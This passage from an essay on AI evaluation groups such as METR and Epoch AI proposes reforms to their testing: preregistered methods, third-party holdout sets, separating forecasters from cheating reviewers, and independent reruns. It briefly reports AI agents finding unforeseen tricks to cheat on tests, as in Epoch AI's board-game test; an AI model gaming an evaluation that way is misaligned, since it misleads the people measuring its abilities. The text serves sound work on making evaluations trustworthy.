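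The groups are also much smaller than official statistical agencies. Epoch AI's largest grant, $22.7 million, would fund the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for about 12 days. At its size, METR can't easily have separate teams to build tests, run them and make forecasts.

### Reforms and their costs

METR could commit to release dates in advance without delaying its results much. If it published new time horizons once a month, results would wait about two weeks longer on average. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best horizon grows by about 10% in two weeks, far less than the margin of error on any recent model. METR could also list the public models it is testing and say when it has given up on an estimate. These measures would reduce its freedom to choose whether a surprising result appears before or after a forecasting question closes. Staff would sometimes have to publish "no reliable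 estimate" on the promised date.

Both groups could register their methods before they see a model's results, including the scaffold, the spending limit, what counts as cheating and how they will calculate the score. Epoch AI did something similar for Open Problems when it listed in advance its reasons for discounting a solution. Testers can't foresee every trick an AI agent might find, as Epoch AI's board-game test showed, so they would need to be able to depart from the registered plan. If they did, they could publish scores under both the old and new rules. The main drawback of registration is the extra time it takes. It would also help less with a study like the one inside Anthropic, which depended on interviews and whatever data the company provided.

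A holdout set kept by a third party would cost more. NIST already runs tests on other people's unpublished data, so this is possible, but the set has to be large to be useful. Suppose a developer's access to some problems raises its model's score on them from 35% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, a tester needs about 170 visible problems and 170 held-out ones of equal difficulty. FrontierMath's larger holdout set has 53 problems. A set of the required size would be very expensive if the problems took experts days to write and check. The third party would also need mathematicians who could find errors in the answers, since keeping a test secret doesn't correct its errors.

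Publishing forecasts under a separate name or on a separate website would make it clearer which figures are measurements, but the same people could still influence both. A better rule would bar staff who review suspected cheating on a test, or decide when its estimate is ready, from publicly forecasting its results. METR would lose some useful forecasts, and with so few staff it might need exceptions. Staff in these roles could instead record their predictions before a test starts, so that outsiders could later check whether METR had spent longer investigating results that surprised those staff.

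The most useful reform would be a second organisation able to rerun the tests, including the private tasks. METR has done some of the groundwork by adopting the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect. It has also released Hawk, its system for running large numbers of tests, which at least one government unit uses. Epoch AI copies time horizons directly from METR, so it is not yet a second check. The UK institute would be more independent, although it helps to fund METR.

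A second organisation could repeat only part of METR's work. Six attempts at every task in version 1.1 of METR's suite make 1,368 runs, but repeating only the 31 longest tasks, which matter most for the best models, would take 186. Those tasks are also the most expensive to run, so the cost would fall proportionally less than the number of runs. METR would have to trust the other organisation with its private tasks, and developers would have to let both groups use the same version of each model. A rerun could reveal errors in scoring or in judging which runs were cheating, but checking METR's estimates of human working time would still require paying people to do the tasks.
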